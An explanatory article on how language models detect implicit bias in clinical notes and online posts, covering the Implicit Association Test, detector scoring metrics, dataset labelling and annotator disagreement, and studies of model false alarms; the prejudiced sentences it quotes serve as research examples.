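# How Reliably Language Models Detect Implicit Bias, and What Their Reported Success Rates Measure

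## What implicit bias is and how detection is scored

Implicit bias in a text is prejudice that readers have to infer, because the writer never states it. Two sentences from an imaginary hospital note show how small the clue can be:

> The patient refused the oxygen mask.
>
> The patient declined the oxygen mask.

The mask stays off in both sentences, and neither contains an insult or mentions a social group. But "refused" suggests a difficult person, while "declined" suggests someone who made a choice. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that screens notes for bias has to detect this difference from the verb alone.

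Axios, in *Language in medical records may be due for an update* (2022), described a study that linked the phrase "refuses oxygen mask" with worse attitudes towards the patient and less pain medication than "not tolerating oxygen mask". Readers in experiments of this kind see a whole chart note, so we can't attribute the effect to a single verb. Participants in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* also listed "refuses", along with "claims" and "denies", among the words that may convey judgment. But "refuses" is accurate when the patient did refuse, and a detector that reads only the sentence cannot determine whether that happened.

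Explicit bias is prejudice stated openly, in a text or in an answer to a direct question. Implicit bias in a text comes through insinuation, framing, stereotype or selective doubt. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) contrasts "Women are weak", which states the prejudice, with "women cry", which leaves the reader to infer the weakness. For medical notes, *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) classifies "junkie" as explicit and "noncompliant" as implicit. "Noncompliant" sounds clinical, but it blames patients for missing their treatment and leaves out whether they had the means to follow it.

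### Three tasks with one name

Researchers use "detecting implicit bias" to mean at least three different tasks, and a model's success rate on one is a poor predictor of its success rate on the others.

In one task, a detector, meaning a model asked whether a text is biased, labels a single sentence or post. The distinctions can be very fine. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) looks for notes that cast doubt on a patient's word. Under its rules, "he insists he has stopped drinking" counts because the verb suggests he may be lying. "He insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not count because it makes the patient sound demanding rather than untruthful, though a search for the word "insists" would return both sentences.

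Another task is to find a pattern across many texts or decisions. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center for fifteen descriptors such as "aggressive", "compliant" and "refuse". They hand-labelled 6,818 sentences and trained a classifier to sort each use as negative, positive or out of context, as in "non-compliant balloon", which refers to equipment. "Refused" was the most common descriptor, with 1,461 uses. After adjusting for health and social circumstances, they found that the odds of having at least one negative descriptor in the notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

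The classifier in that study labelled sentences "negative", never "biased". What might be called bias appears in the comparison between groups. Sun and colleagues warn that the descriptors need not reflect prejudice in individual doctors, since "noncompliant" may instead reflect a patient's poverty or distrust of medicine. The result also depends on the comparison group. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found that patients with the disease had 2.46 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with Black patients without it, but similar odds to patients with opioid use disorder. Doctors often treat sickle cell pain with opioids, so the descriptors may be associated more with opioid use than with race.

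Patterns of this kind can also be too faint to notice in single notes. In 13 million notes, Beach and colleagues found language that undermined the patient's credibility in 0.82%, with odds 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. They excluded two subtler signs of doubt, quotation marks around the patient's words and verbs that present the patient's account as hearsay, because clinicians often use both without doubting the patient. That was sensible for a count, but avoiding false alarms this way removes the most implicit language first, so the count covers the more overt end of the range.

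The remaining job is to test a model for its own implicit bias, which is a stereotyped pattern in its associations or choices that it does not state when asked directly. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) measures this bias with a word association test in which a model pairs names such as Ben and Julia with career and family words. A model that pairs Julia with all the family words could still be good at labeling texts. Lin and Li use the term "detection methods" for tests of a model's own bias, so a search for "implicit bias detection" may turn up a paper in which no model labels any text.

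### The test behind the term

The term "implicit bias" comes from psychology, where it refers to acting on stereotypes without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are suited to the same careers but may still distrust feedback from female co-workers. Asking people like Frank for their views won't reveal this bias, so psychologists looked for tests that don't rely on self-report.

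*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the best known of these, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), with a thought experiment. It is easy to say "hello" to male faces and male names and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible. If "hello" instead goes with male faces and female names, and "goodbye" with female faces and male names, most people would slow down or make mistakes, because they already associate male faces with male names and female faces with female names. The size of the slowdown measures the strength of that association.

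The race version replaces the faces with names typical of Black or White Americans and the second set with pleasant and unpleasant words. A person sorts both sets with two keys and never gives an opinion about race. If the person sorts faster when White names and pleasant words share a key than when Black names and pleasant words do, the test indicates a stronger association of White with pleasant. The modern score, called D, is the difference in average response time between the two pairings, divided by the spread of that person's response times. In one review with over 700,000 participants, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more than 70% of the White participants linked Black faces with negative words and White faces with positive ones more easily than the reverse.

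A single score on the Implicit Association Test shows rather little about any one person. The test's inventor and 21 co-authors report in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) that the correlation between a first and a second sitting averaged 0.50 over 58 studies. Roughly half of the variation in single scores is therefore stable, and the rest changes with the occasion. They consider this reliable enough for comparing groups but not for diagnosing an individual. Averaging repeated tests helps, as it does with blood pressure readings. The average of eight tests reached a reliability of 0.89, as the standard formula for averaged tests predicts: 8 × 0.50 / (1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89.

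The main dispute is over validity, whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, rather than reliability, whether its results repeat. Scores on indirect tests correlate weakly with answers to direct questions, at about 0.20 to 0.25. Supporters of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) long took this gap as a sign that it reached attitudes people cannot or will not report. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that both methods measure mostly the same attitudes and that the IAT measures them with a lot of error. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, likewise conclude that asking people directly is usually the better option. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht highlights a finding they cite, that people can predict their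 own scores with surprising accuracy, which would be odd if the scores reflected attitudes people could not access.

The best recent evidence comes from *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), an adversarial collaboration, which is a study that researchers on opposing sides design together. Among its 2,114 White American participants, self-reports explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect tests explained about another 2.5%. *Willful Incompetence*, a Replication Index blog post on the project, objects that two versions of the IAT can agree because they share the same errors. In its reanalysis, the common factor behind the indirect tests correlated at about 0.8 with self-reported bias.

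For individuals, these results favour the sceptics, though 2.5% is not zero. They leave open whether unintended bias exists outside the laboratory. According to Inzlicht, Gawronski thinks that it probably does and that the tests distracted researchers from studying it.

The meaning of "implicit" has shifted. In medicine it often still refers to the clinician's mind. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* defines implicit bias as the automatic activation of stereotypes, which may override deliberate thought. Corneille and Béna (2022) discuss a proposal to reserve the term for unconscious effects of social cues on behaviour, which would make scores on indirect tests largely irrelevant. Greenwald and colleagues now prefer a more modest meaning, "indirectly measured". This meaning is the practical one for language models, because direct and indirect tests can be told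 apart without deciding whether a model has an unconscious. In a direct test the question makes the purpose plain, while in an indirect test researchers infer bias from associations or choices.

### How to score a detector

Suppose people have labelled 20 texts as biased and 80 as unbiased, and a detector then processes all 100.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
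| Labelled biased | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Labelled unbiased | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Most of the figures in the literature come from a table like this one.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all texts labelled biased | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Hit rate (recall) | Share of biased texts that the detector flags | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of unbiased texts that the detector flags | 12 / 80 | 15% |
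| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are labelled biased | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the labels | (18 + 68) / 100 | 86% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and hit rate | 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) | 0.72 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 90% of biased texts, even though four in ten of its flags are wrong.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be, so a detector cannot get a good F1 from high recall alone. When there are several categories, researchers often average their F1 scores to get macro F1. Sun and colleagues' three-category classifier had a macro F1 of 0.935.

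Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The detector flags 30% of the texts, and the labellers marked 20% as biased. If the detector flagged 30% at random, it would agree with the labellers on "biased" for 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of texts and on "unbiased" for 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, or 62% in total. The observed agreement is 86%, and kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible: (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers use the same statistic to check whether two human labellers agree with each other.

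All these figures depend on a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must seem before the detector labels a text biased. With a lower threshold, the detector might catch the two biased texts it missed but also flag some of the 68 it correctly labeled unbiased.

Base rates differ widely between test sets and real archives. In the 5,043 sentences that Chen and colleagues used, the base rate was 64.4%, because the creators of the set had picked sentences containing words such as "noncompliant" and "agitated". *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes. A detector will be less precise on notes like these than on the test set.

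The prompt is the text the model receives, which includes the instruction, the passage to judge and perhaps a definition of bias. Zero-shot prompting gives the model no labelled examples, while few-shot prompting includes a few in the prompt. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is, so at a high temperature the same prompt can easily produce different answers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues compared zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned detectors on clinical notes.

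### Who uses detectors, and what mistakes cost

Social media platforms can use detectors to select posts for review or removal. Missed demeaning posts stay up, and false alarms take down legitimate speech, possibly by people describing prejudice they have experienced. Developers who audit training data face a similar trade-off. A missed stereotype may end up in the next model, while false alarms discard usable writing, some of it by or about the groups the audit should protect.

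A loaded phrase that a model misses in a hospital admission note can follow a patient from one doctor to the next. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes by hand and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. If the phrase leads doctors to doubt what the patient reports, the possible harms include untreated pain, delayed diagnoses and wrong treatments, according to Beach and colleagues. Each false alarm does less harm, but the harm accumulates. A doctor who sees accurate sentences flagged day after day may stop reading the flags, or may change every "refused" to "declined", even where a colleague needs to know that the patient objected strongly.

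When researchers use a model to label thousands of texts, its errors affect their statistics. Errors that are equally common across groups tend to obscure a real difference between them, while errors that are more common for one group can create a false difference. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 15% of the unbiased notes about Black patients and 10% of those about White patients, a racial gap appears even if doctors wrote about both groups in the same way. Chen and colleagues checked for uneven errors by comparing hit rates and false alarm rates across sex, age and race.

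## Who decides which texts are biased

The worked example above began with 20 texts labelled biased and 80 labelled unbiased. Every hit rate, false alarm rate and F1 score is calculated by comparing a detector's answers with labels like these. Researchers produce the labels in four steps. They collect texts, write down what counts as biased, recruit annotators (the people who read and label the texts), and merge the annotators' votes into one label per text. A different choice at any step can change a detector's score even if the detector stays the same.

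Current tests still use three older datasets. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines all three with nine others in one benchmark.

### Three answer keys that later tests reuse

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) looked for implicit hate among people they expected to write it. They took the three most-followed Twitter accounts for each of eight types of US hate group listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which gave them 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets that contained one of an ideology's 25 most distinctive words, then removed any that an older classifier labelled offensive or that contained a word from either of two lists of swearwords and hate terms.

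Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, sorted the remaining tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. The majority vote produced 933 explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 non-hateful tweets. The workers found it too hard to divide the implicit tweets into six finer types, such as irony and white grievance, and their agreement stayed below 30%. The researchers therefore trained three assistants until their agreement reached 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The assistants also judged that 756 of the 4,909 implicit tweets, about 15%, were not hateful. To get more examples of the rarer types, the team added tweets that a classifier had picked out and posts from two other collections. The final set has 22,584 texts, 6,346 of them implicit hate.

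Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, wanted annotators to write down what a post implies. Most listeners who hear "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" infer that women are less qualified, though the speaker never says so. The resulting Social Bias Inference Corpus holds 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Nearly a third of them come from three Reddit forums for offensive jokes, which is an odd place to learn what subtle prejudice looks like. Annotators answered up to seven questions per post:

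- whether it could offend anyone
- whether the writer meant to offend
- whether it was lewd
- whether it targeted a group or only an individual
- which group it targeted
- what it implied about that group
- whether the writer seemed to belong to the group

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the *ToxiGen* dataset by giving the language model GPT-3 a handful of hostile or harmless sentences about one of 13 minority groups and letting it continue the list. They labelled each of the 274,186 generated sentences according to its prompt, so a sentence that followed hostile examples counted as toxic even if nobody had read it.

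That shortcut produced many wrong labels. People rated a sample of 8,960 sentences. Of those that GPT-3 had written from hostile prompts in the ordinary way, they judged only 58% toxic. The figure was 67% for sentences from a second method, which steers GPT-3 towards text that misleads a toxicity classifier, but the ordinary method supplied about 95% of the set. If the sample is typical, more than 50,000 of the roughly 137,000 sentences labelled toxic would not seem toxic to these raters. (The abstract's figure of 94.5% is the share of sentences raters found toxic that they also considered hate speech.) Majumdar and colleagues sensibly count a ToxiGen sentence as biased only when human ratings support it.

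| Set | Texts | Source of the main label | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 22,584 | Majority of three crowd workers, then trained assistants for implicit hate | All three workers agreed on 45.6% of tweets, at least two on 95.3% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 44,671 | Three crowd workers per post | Pairs agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time (alpha 0.51) |
| ToxiGen | 274,186 | The prompt; three raters each for 792 test sentences | All three raters agreed on 55.2% of the test sentences, at least two on 93.4% (Fleiss' kappa 0.46) |

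Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa and also corrects for chance agreement. This correction matters a great deal when one answer is rare. Annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus agreed 94% of the time on whether the writer belonged to the targeted group, but alpha was only 0.17 because almost everyone answered "no" to almost every post.

The three datasets also overlap. Latent Hatred borrowed posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. ToxiGen took its hostile examples from two collections that the corpus also draws on, and its raters came from a pool of workers with experience of the corpus's labelling project. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence that a detector works than good results on three independent tests would be.

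### What counts as implicit

ToxiGen treats a text as implicit if it contains no word from a list of profanities, and 98.2% of its sentences qualify. "Women are incompetent at work" would count as implicit under this rule, although it states its prejudice openly. *Gender Bias in Text* (Doughman and Khreich, 2022) gives the same sentence as an example of hostile sexism.

Latent Hatred defines implicit hate better, as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group, but some of its examples are hardly indirect, such as "All immigration of non-whites should be ended". A model may therefore achieve a high hit rate on "implicit hate" partly by detecting open prejudice expressed without offensive words, so the hit rate is not a reliable measure of skill at inference.

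Other datasets use different criteria. The Social Bias Inference Corpus labels posts by whether they could be offensive to anyone, a low bar meant to catch more cases. In the hospital sentences that Chen and colleagues used, a sentence counts as stigmatizing if it portrays the patient's behaviour negatively. Datasets can also categorize the same prejudice differently. Majumdar and colleagues found bias against Arabs classified under race in one source and under religion in another, and had to make their own rule.

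Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, measured how changing the definition of hate speech affects detection. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, judged the same 3,728 test sentences under seven definitions, including ones modelled on Reddit's rules and on the Croatian criminal code. Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false alarm rate ranged from 32% under the Reddit definition to 47% under the Croatian one. Qwen instead had its lowest false alarm rate, 21%, under the Croatian definition, but it missed 18% of the hateful sentences under that definition, compared with 3% under the Reddit one.

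Dragomir used the same answer key for all seven definitions, which makes those misses harder to interpret. The Croatian definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred. "I care more about the dirt under my shoe than about women" is contemptuous, but it's debatable whether it incites anyone. A model that answers "no" because it correctly applies this narrow definition is marked wrong. Some of Qwen's extra errors may come from following the definition, and nobody can tell how many without relabelling the sentences for each definition.

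### Choosing sentences by keyword

Biased sentences are rare in most archives, so researchers usually search for suspicious words before annotators start reading. Chen and colleagues found their sentences through such a search of hospital discharge summaries. Two members of a team of one clinician and two research assistants labelled each sentence, and all three settled disputes by discussion. The annotators' kappa exceeded 0.9, far above the kappas for Latent Hatred and ToxiGen. Agreement was probably higher partly because the search had already found the suspicious expression, and the annotators only had to decide how the writer had used it.

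The hypothetical note "Rates pain 10/10 while laughing at her phone" casts doubt on the patient without using an obviously loaded word. A keyword search would not find it, so it would never reach an annotator or count as a miss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may excel at explicit stigma but does not fully capture implicit forms. Their best prompt has the same weakness because it directs the model's attention to the keyword.

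This gap can be large. Suppose the keywords find half of the biased sentences in an archive, and a detector flags 90% of those. If the hospital runs the detector only on sentences with keywords, it catches 45% of the biased sentences in the archive, although the rate measured in the test was 90%. If the hospital runs the detector on every sentence, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, and the test can't narrow that range.

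*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, a study of how clinicians write about patients such as transgender people, defends keyword filtering as necessary for reliable annotation but warns that it may inflate estimates of how common stigmatizing language is. Random sampling avoids this distortion but requires more reading. ElSherief and colleagues list one earlier dataset, a random sample of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, in which only 9.1% were hateful. Gab is a known gathering place for white supremacists, so hateful language would presumably be far rarer in ordinary text.

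### One sentence or a pattern

Doughman and Khreich label this sentence as gender bias:

> A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest.

The sentence "A programmer must carry his laptop with him to work" counts as biased because "his" refers to any programmer, which treats programmers as male. Using "she" to refer to any nurse counts as biased for the same reason. To find such sentences, the researchers searched the web for 1,156 occupations combined with gendered pronouns. Nine annotators labelled 700 of the results, and their agreement (an alpha of 0.75) was high for this field.

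The labels follow a grammatical rule. To enlarge the set to 3,510 sentences, Doughman and Khreich took sentences with "his/her" and made two versions of each, one with "his" and one with "her", both labeled "biased". "How often does a programmer update her skills?" is therefore labeled "biased", although it runs against the stereotype. If a writer alternated between "he" and "she" for both nurses and programmers, every such sentence would be labeled "biased", even though the writer showed no preference.

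One defense of the labels is that a generic "he" or "she" always leaves somebody out, and style guides do object to it. But a single sentence can't show that the writer stereotypes nurses. That requires a comparison, such as how often the writer uses "she" for nurses and how often for surgeons. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their Chicago hospital notes. Doughman and Khreich also acknowledge that a lone sentence may not show that "she" refers to a particular nurse named earlier, and they plan to label paragraphs in future.

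*Fifty Shades of Bias* (2023) defines gender bias for its annotators as "systematic, unequal treatment based on one's gender", but asks them to compare four isolated statements. One statement, "She was driving carelessly and got the car dented", could be a sexist cliché about women drivers or an accurate account of what happened. Annotators pick the most and the least negatively biased of the four, so statements are ranked by degree instead of being labelled biased or unbiased. If none of the four is biased, however, annotators must still pick the most negative one, so a low-ranking sentence may only be unpleasant.

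### When annotators disagree

The agreement figures for the older datasets make agreement look stronger than it was. In Latent Hatred, at least two of three workers agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. The other 49.7% got their label by a two-to-one vote, and the merged labels don't distinguish these tweets from the unanimous ones. For ToxiGen's test sentences, the corresponding share is 38%.

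One view is that split votes are mostly noise. Crowd workers get tired, misread things or click at random, and voting cancels many of these errors. If there is a right answer and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time, a majority of three finds it 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Latent Hatred gives this view some support, since trained assistants reached moderate agreement on distinctions that crowd workers had failed to make.

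The other view is that disagreement among annotators is informative. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite studies that attribute most disagreement to systematic causes, such as ambiguity and missing context, and little to carelessness. Majority voting also fails when most annotators lack some relevant knowledge, because they outvote anyone who has it. ToxiGen's raters judged a sentence thanking a group called "MGTOW" to be harmless, and Hartvigsen and colleagues suspect they did not recognise the group as misogynistic.

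Whether disagreement between annotators is error or information depends on whether careful readers would reach the same answer. Training raises agreement, but it may do so by teaching annotators the researchers' conventions. For implicit bias, treating disagreement as information seems better justified, because the prejudice lies in what readers infer. A remark that a third of readers take as an insult differs from one that offends nobody, but a majority vote labels both "unbiased".

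### How disagreement limits a score

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested whether models agree with some groups of annotators more than others. They used four datasets with known annotator demographics: two on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts with three prompts each, producing 75,223 labels. The researchers compared these with each annotator's label, then used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors affect a yes-or-no outcome, to predict when model and annotator would agree.

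Label entropy, −Σ p log p / log n, measured how much annotators disagreed, where p is the share of annotators who chose a label and n is the number of labels. It is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread out. Entropy was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator, with higher entropy predicting less agreement. The choice of model and prompt had smaller and less consistent effects. Annotators' gender, race and education mattered little. The estimated probability of a model agreeing with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.50 means no preference, and the group with higher agreement changed from dataset to dataset. For instance, models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets.

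Brown and colleagues recognise that the entropy result is partly arithmetic, because no label can match more than half of the annotators when they split evenly. The study also reduced race to white and non-white, which could hide differences between smaller groups, and none of its tasks was implicit bias detection. Still, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found something similar for sexism. With six annotators per tweet, demographics explained about 8% of the variation in labels, and the content of the tweet explained far more.

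Who sits on the panel can still matter, despite both results. The annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus were 82% White and 4% Black. Even if race has a small effect on average, a panel could still misjudge a particular post whose meaning only a few readers know. *From Context to Care*, a commentary on Chen and colleagues' study, points out that clinicians, patients and communities use language differently, and argues for involving the people affected in building detectors.

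Disagreement among readers also limits the score a detector can be expected to get. Suppose readers fully agree on 40 of 100 texts, split 80 to 20 on another 30, and split 60 to 40 on the last 30. The best possible detector gives the more common answer every time, but the answer key comes from three readers chosen at random. They will sometimes vote the other way, so even this detector will sometimes be marked wrong.

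| Readers who give the more common answer | Texts | Chance that a panel of three votes that way | Expected matches with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 100% | 40.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 89.6% | 26.9 |
| 60% | 30 | 64.8% | 19.4 |
| All texts | 100 | | 86.3 |

This detector always gives the answer most readers would give, yet its expected accuracy is only about 86%, and 65% on the most contested texts. A detector could beat this ceiling by luck, or by learning the panel's habits from its labels, but neither would make it better at recognising bias. The example also assumes fairly mild disagreement. Panels of three would be unanimous on about 64% of these texts, compared with 45.6% in Latent Hatred and 55.2% of ToxiGen's test sentences, although both sets used three answer categories, which made unanimity harder.

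The alternative is to keep the votes as a distribution. If two of three annotators call a text biased, the answer key records 0.67, and the detector has to estimate that share. Ni and colleagues score the estimate by its distance from the human figure, so an answer of 0.67 has no error and a confident "biased", or 1, has an error of 0.33. They found that models do this better when asked what share of annotators would say yes than when researchers run them ten times and count the answers. On contested texts, models trained to reason towards a single correct answer came closer to the human split than comparable conventional models in only 18% of comparisons.

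Estimating the distribution of readers' judgments takes more annotations per text than most datasets collect. If 60% of all readers find a text biased, three randomly chosen annotators will still all call it biased 22% of the time, and the answer key will then show a contested text as a clear case. Ni and colleagues therefore used only texts with more than three annotations, which would exclude the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the crowd labels of Latent Hatred.

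## What models react to in a text, and why they disagree

Even if the labels were perfect, a detector would still have to judge each text from its words. It can usually recognize open prejudice from the words alone. When the prejudice is implicit, it has to work out which group the writer means, recover the unstated claim, supply the background knowledge behind that claim, and judge the writer's intent, because people also quote, report and mock prejudice. Language models may not follow these steps in order, but each step can produce a different kind of mistake.

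Most of the evidence comes from tests on hate speech, where researchers have the largest datasets. Hate speech is usually harsher than the bias in a hospital note, so the results are only a rough guide to subtler prejudice.

### How each step fails

A writer can target a group without mentioning it. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, quote the sentence "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which they read as a joke about enslaved people thrown overboard during the slave trade. A detector that misses the reference can judge the sentence only as an odd remark about a drink.

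*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve". The group it targets is easier to guess. The hard part is recognizing that this slogan about the Bible implies that gay relationships are wrong.

Background knowledge can mislead a detector as well as help it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes a post warning people that becoming a "groyper" will damage their lives. Groypers are a far-right movement in the United States, so the post criticises extremists. A classifier given only the post did not flag it as hateful, but it did when Brook and Markov added a paragraph about groypers and their ideology.

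Intent is often impossible to judge from one sentence. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", another example from Wang, Tao and colleagues, could be admiration or mockery. Brook and Markov cite a study in which annotators labelled 18% of posts abusive when they saw the posts alone, but 10% when they could read the surrounding conversation. People therefore make some of the same errors as detectors when they judge isolated posts.

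### Benign news flagged as hate

An early test of language models found many errors in the other direction, where the model read hostility into harmless text. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, took 1,200 posts from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 260 sentences from ToxiGen. Half of each set was hateful, and they removed anything with profanity. Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the texts with five kinds of prompt:

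- a plain yes-or-no question
- a choice between "A: Yes" and "B: No"
- a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral"
- a yes-or-no question that also asked for an explanation
- a yes-or-no question that also asked who the target was

Zhang and colleagues report precision and hit rates. Because half the texts were hateful, the false alarm rate can be calculated as hit rate × (1 − precision) / precision. For Latent Hatred, the results ranged as follows across the five prompts.

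| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63% to 76% | 20% to 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% to 93% | 33% to 63% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% to 99.8% | 51% to 99% |

With one prompt, Mixtral flagged 99.8% of the harmful posts but also about 99% of the harmless ones, so its answers carried almost no information.

One of the harmless posts was "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reads like a news headline. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to the combination of a sensitive group and a sensitive topic. As evidence, they note that the false alarms mostly disappeared on ToxiGen, whose harmless sentences tend to lack one or the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo raised none there.

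This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the three datasets differ in many other ways. Mixtral's results also don't fit it very well. With the A-or-B prompt, the model flagged every post from the Social Bias Inference Corpus but only 16% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. A tendency to flag sensitive topics can't explain both results, so the answer format must have played a part. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been correct. The tweets labelled harmless in Latent Hatred come from hate groups' own accounts, where a headline about crime may serve a hateful purpose, and Brook and Markov found several tweets in the set that seemed mislabelled or open to more than one reading.

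### What newer models react to

All three of those models are long out of date. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether later models still overreact by giving eleven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmless comments from news websites. Larger models tended to raise fewer false alarms, and every model raised more when a comment contained offensive words.

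In a wider test with three datasets, GPT-4o was roughly five times as likely to raise a false alarm on a comment with offensive words as on one without. Wang, Yu and colleagues stress that about half of the false alarms were on comments without offensive words, but there were 65,681 of those comments and only 12,107 with offensive words.

They then looked for subtler triggers by asking three models to imagine who might have written a comment, and where. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories were more prominent in the scenes the models invented for wrongly flagged comments than in those for comments they had passed. Race and gender made little difference. An imagined scene may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They added a line before each of 5,000 harmless comments saying that it came from a discussion about politics, or about a neutral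 subject. The political line raised the false alarm rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 13 to 45 extra flags per model. Topic therefore influences the verdict but explains very few of the false alarms.

Swearing is a much stronger trigger. Ye and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences grouped by the skill they test. When they replaced the swear word in a harmless sentence with a blank, accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. Adding a swear word to the end of a harmless sentence sharply reduced accuracy, and more so for the larger models. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, did best. The general-purpose models were also consistently weaker on hateful sentences without profanity, which is worrying for implicit bias because a polite insinuation gives a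 detector that relies on swear words little to detect.

The cleanest test of how models react to groups is *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, November 2026). It used 421 HateCheck templates, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Four current models judged every version: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

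For each group, the researchers calculated an excess error:

Δ(g) = average over templates of [ e(g) − average of e(h) over the other six groups h ]

The value e is 1 if the model got that version of the sentence wrong and 0 otherwise. If a model misses the sentence about women but catches the other six versions, the template adds 1 to the excess for women before averaging. If it also misses two of the others, the template adds 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. A template the model misses for every group adds 0, so the measure isolates the effect of the group's name.

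All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95% on HateCheck overall, but Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax missed only two such sentences in total.

The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 templates it missed. Wang and Song rightly don't treat these explanations as evidence of the model's internal reasoning, but the explanations do show where it failed. Hy4 didn't count the sentence as being about a group, even though it names women. The sentence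 can be read as aimed at one person, but that reading applies equally to the version about trans people.

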